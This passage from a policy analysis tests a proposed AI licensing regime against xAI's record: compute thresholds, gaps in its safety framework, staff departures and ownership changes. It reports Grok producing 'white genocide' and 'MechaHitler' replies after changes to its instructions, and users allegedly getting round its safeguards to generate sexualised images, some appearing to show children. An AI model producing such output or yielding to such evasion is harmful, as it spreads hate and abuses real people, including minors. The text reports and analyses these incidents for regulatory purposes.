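xAI would have qualified for the veterans' terms. The Washington Examiner reported at its launch that the team had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research and Microsoft Research, among other places, and that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, advised it. Its growth was extraordinary. Epoch AI puts Grok-2, released in August 2024, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok-3, released six months later, at 4.6 × 10^26, about 15 times as much.

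The first hold point would have come before Grok-2 under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or before Grok-3 under one of 10^26. It need not have delayed Grok-3, because a 60-day review would have fitted within the construction period of xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus cluster. Musk, quoted in Fortune (2024), said the cluster took 122 days to build and came online at the start of September 2024. xAI then doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92 days, according to the company's *Our gigafactory of compute*. A rule requiring inspection when computing power triples would not have covered that expansion.

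A computing cap of 10^26 FLOP would have ruled out Grok-3 as xAI built it. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to exceed that amount, so the cap would have stopped a newcomer from overtaking every established developer in scale. None of the incidents below came from the size of that training run, so the cap would have restricted xAI heavily without preventing any publicly known problem. This doesn't prove the cap useless, because it is meant to prevent rarer and worse events.

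Requiring written release criteria before the first large run would have exposed a gap at xAI. In its draft risk framework of 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. It released Grok-3 a week after the draft. The next public version, which included quantitative thresholds, appears to be the one that xAI (2025) dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch of Grok 4. That December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed eight companies with conditions for halting development, and xAI was not among them.

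xAI (2026) adopted a framework in June 2026 that commits it to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The framework refers to thresholds but gives no figures for them, and it doesn't provide for independent safety reviewers. Under a licence, xAI would have had to explain to the regulator why it had removed the figures.

#### The chatbot incidents of 2025

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that broke the company's internal policies. xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and a review before any employee could change the instructions, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

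Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained that a code update had brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Neither incident would have triggered a hold point tied to capability, because neither change made the model more capable. Inspectors who visited soon after the first incident might have found the weakness behind the second, but only if they had looked beyond the promised fix. A review of edits to the instructions may not cover a code update that restores old instructions. A withdrawal drill would have been more likely to shorten the 16 hours.

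#### The images of early 2026

Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 over sexualised images that users made with Grok. The Oregon complaint cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of about 3 million such images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters, pre-release testing and outside evaluation.

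These are allegations. The company told Newsweek that the users had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company also denies liability in a British lawmaker's case over fake images of her.

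Outside testers attacking the safeguards before release would probably have found the problem. But the package requires such testing only for models near a danger threshold, and an image generator may not be near one, so the package would most likely have missed the worst documented harm in xAI's history. A deployment cap would have limited the harm. At 200,000 images a week and the same mix of requests, users would have made about 1,600 images that appeared to show children, instead of 23,000. That is still far too many, so a licence would need a separate rule for new features that can cause this kind of abuse.

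If the 18 months had started when Colossus came online, xAI would have applied for a full licence around November 2025, and the images would have appeared while the regulator was considering the application. If the period had started with Grok-2's training, xAI might already have held a full licence when the images appeared.

#### Staff and owners

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The draft condition on safety staff would have given the regulator notice before xAI dismissed its safety reviewer or auditor, but not before it dismissed an ordinary engineer. If his claim is true, he would have needed a protected way to reach the regulator himself.

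The founders' departures would have triggered an inspection. About half had left by February 2026 and the rest by the end of March, when Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Any easier terms xAI had received because of its veterans would have lapsed by then.

Its ownership had changed as well. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, and since October it has been called SpaceXSI. A licence tied to the owners, managers and model weights would have followed Grok through these changes. The regulator would also have reviewed the merger with X, which gave Grok direct access to a very large audience. By March 2026, SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across the two services, of whom 117 million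 used Grok's AI features. The number using those features was up from 89 million three months earlier, too small a rise to trigger an inspection under a rule that requires a fivefold increase in users.

xAI did not look safer to outside reviewers as it got older. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved it from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its grades are not neutral. But if the provisional licence period had started with Colossus, it would have ended four months before that grade, and a regulator that had granted a full licence on time would have had to revoke it.
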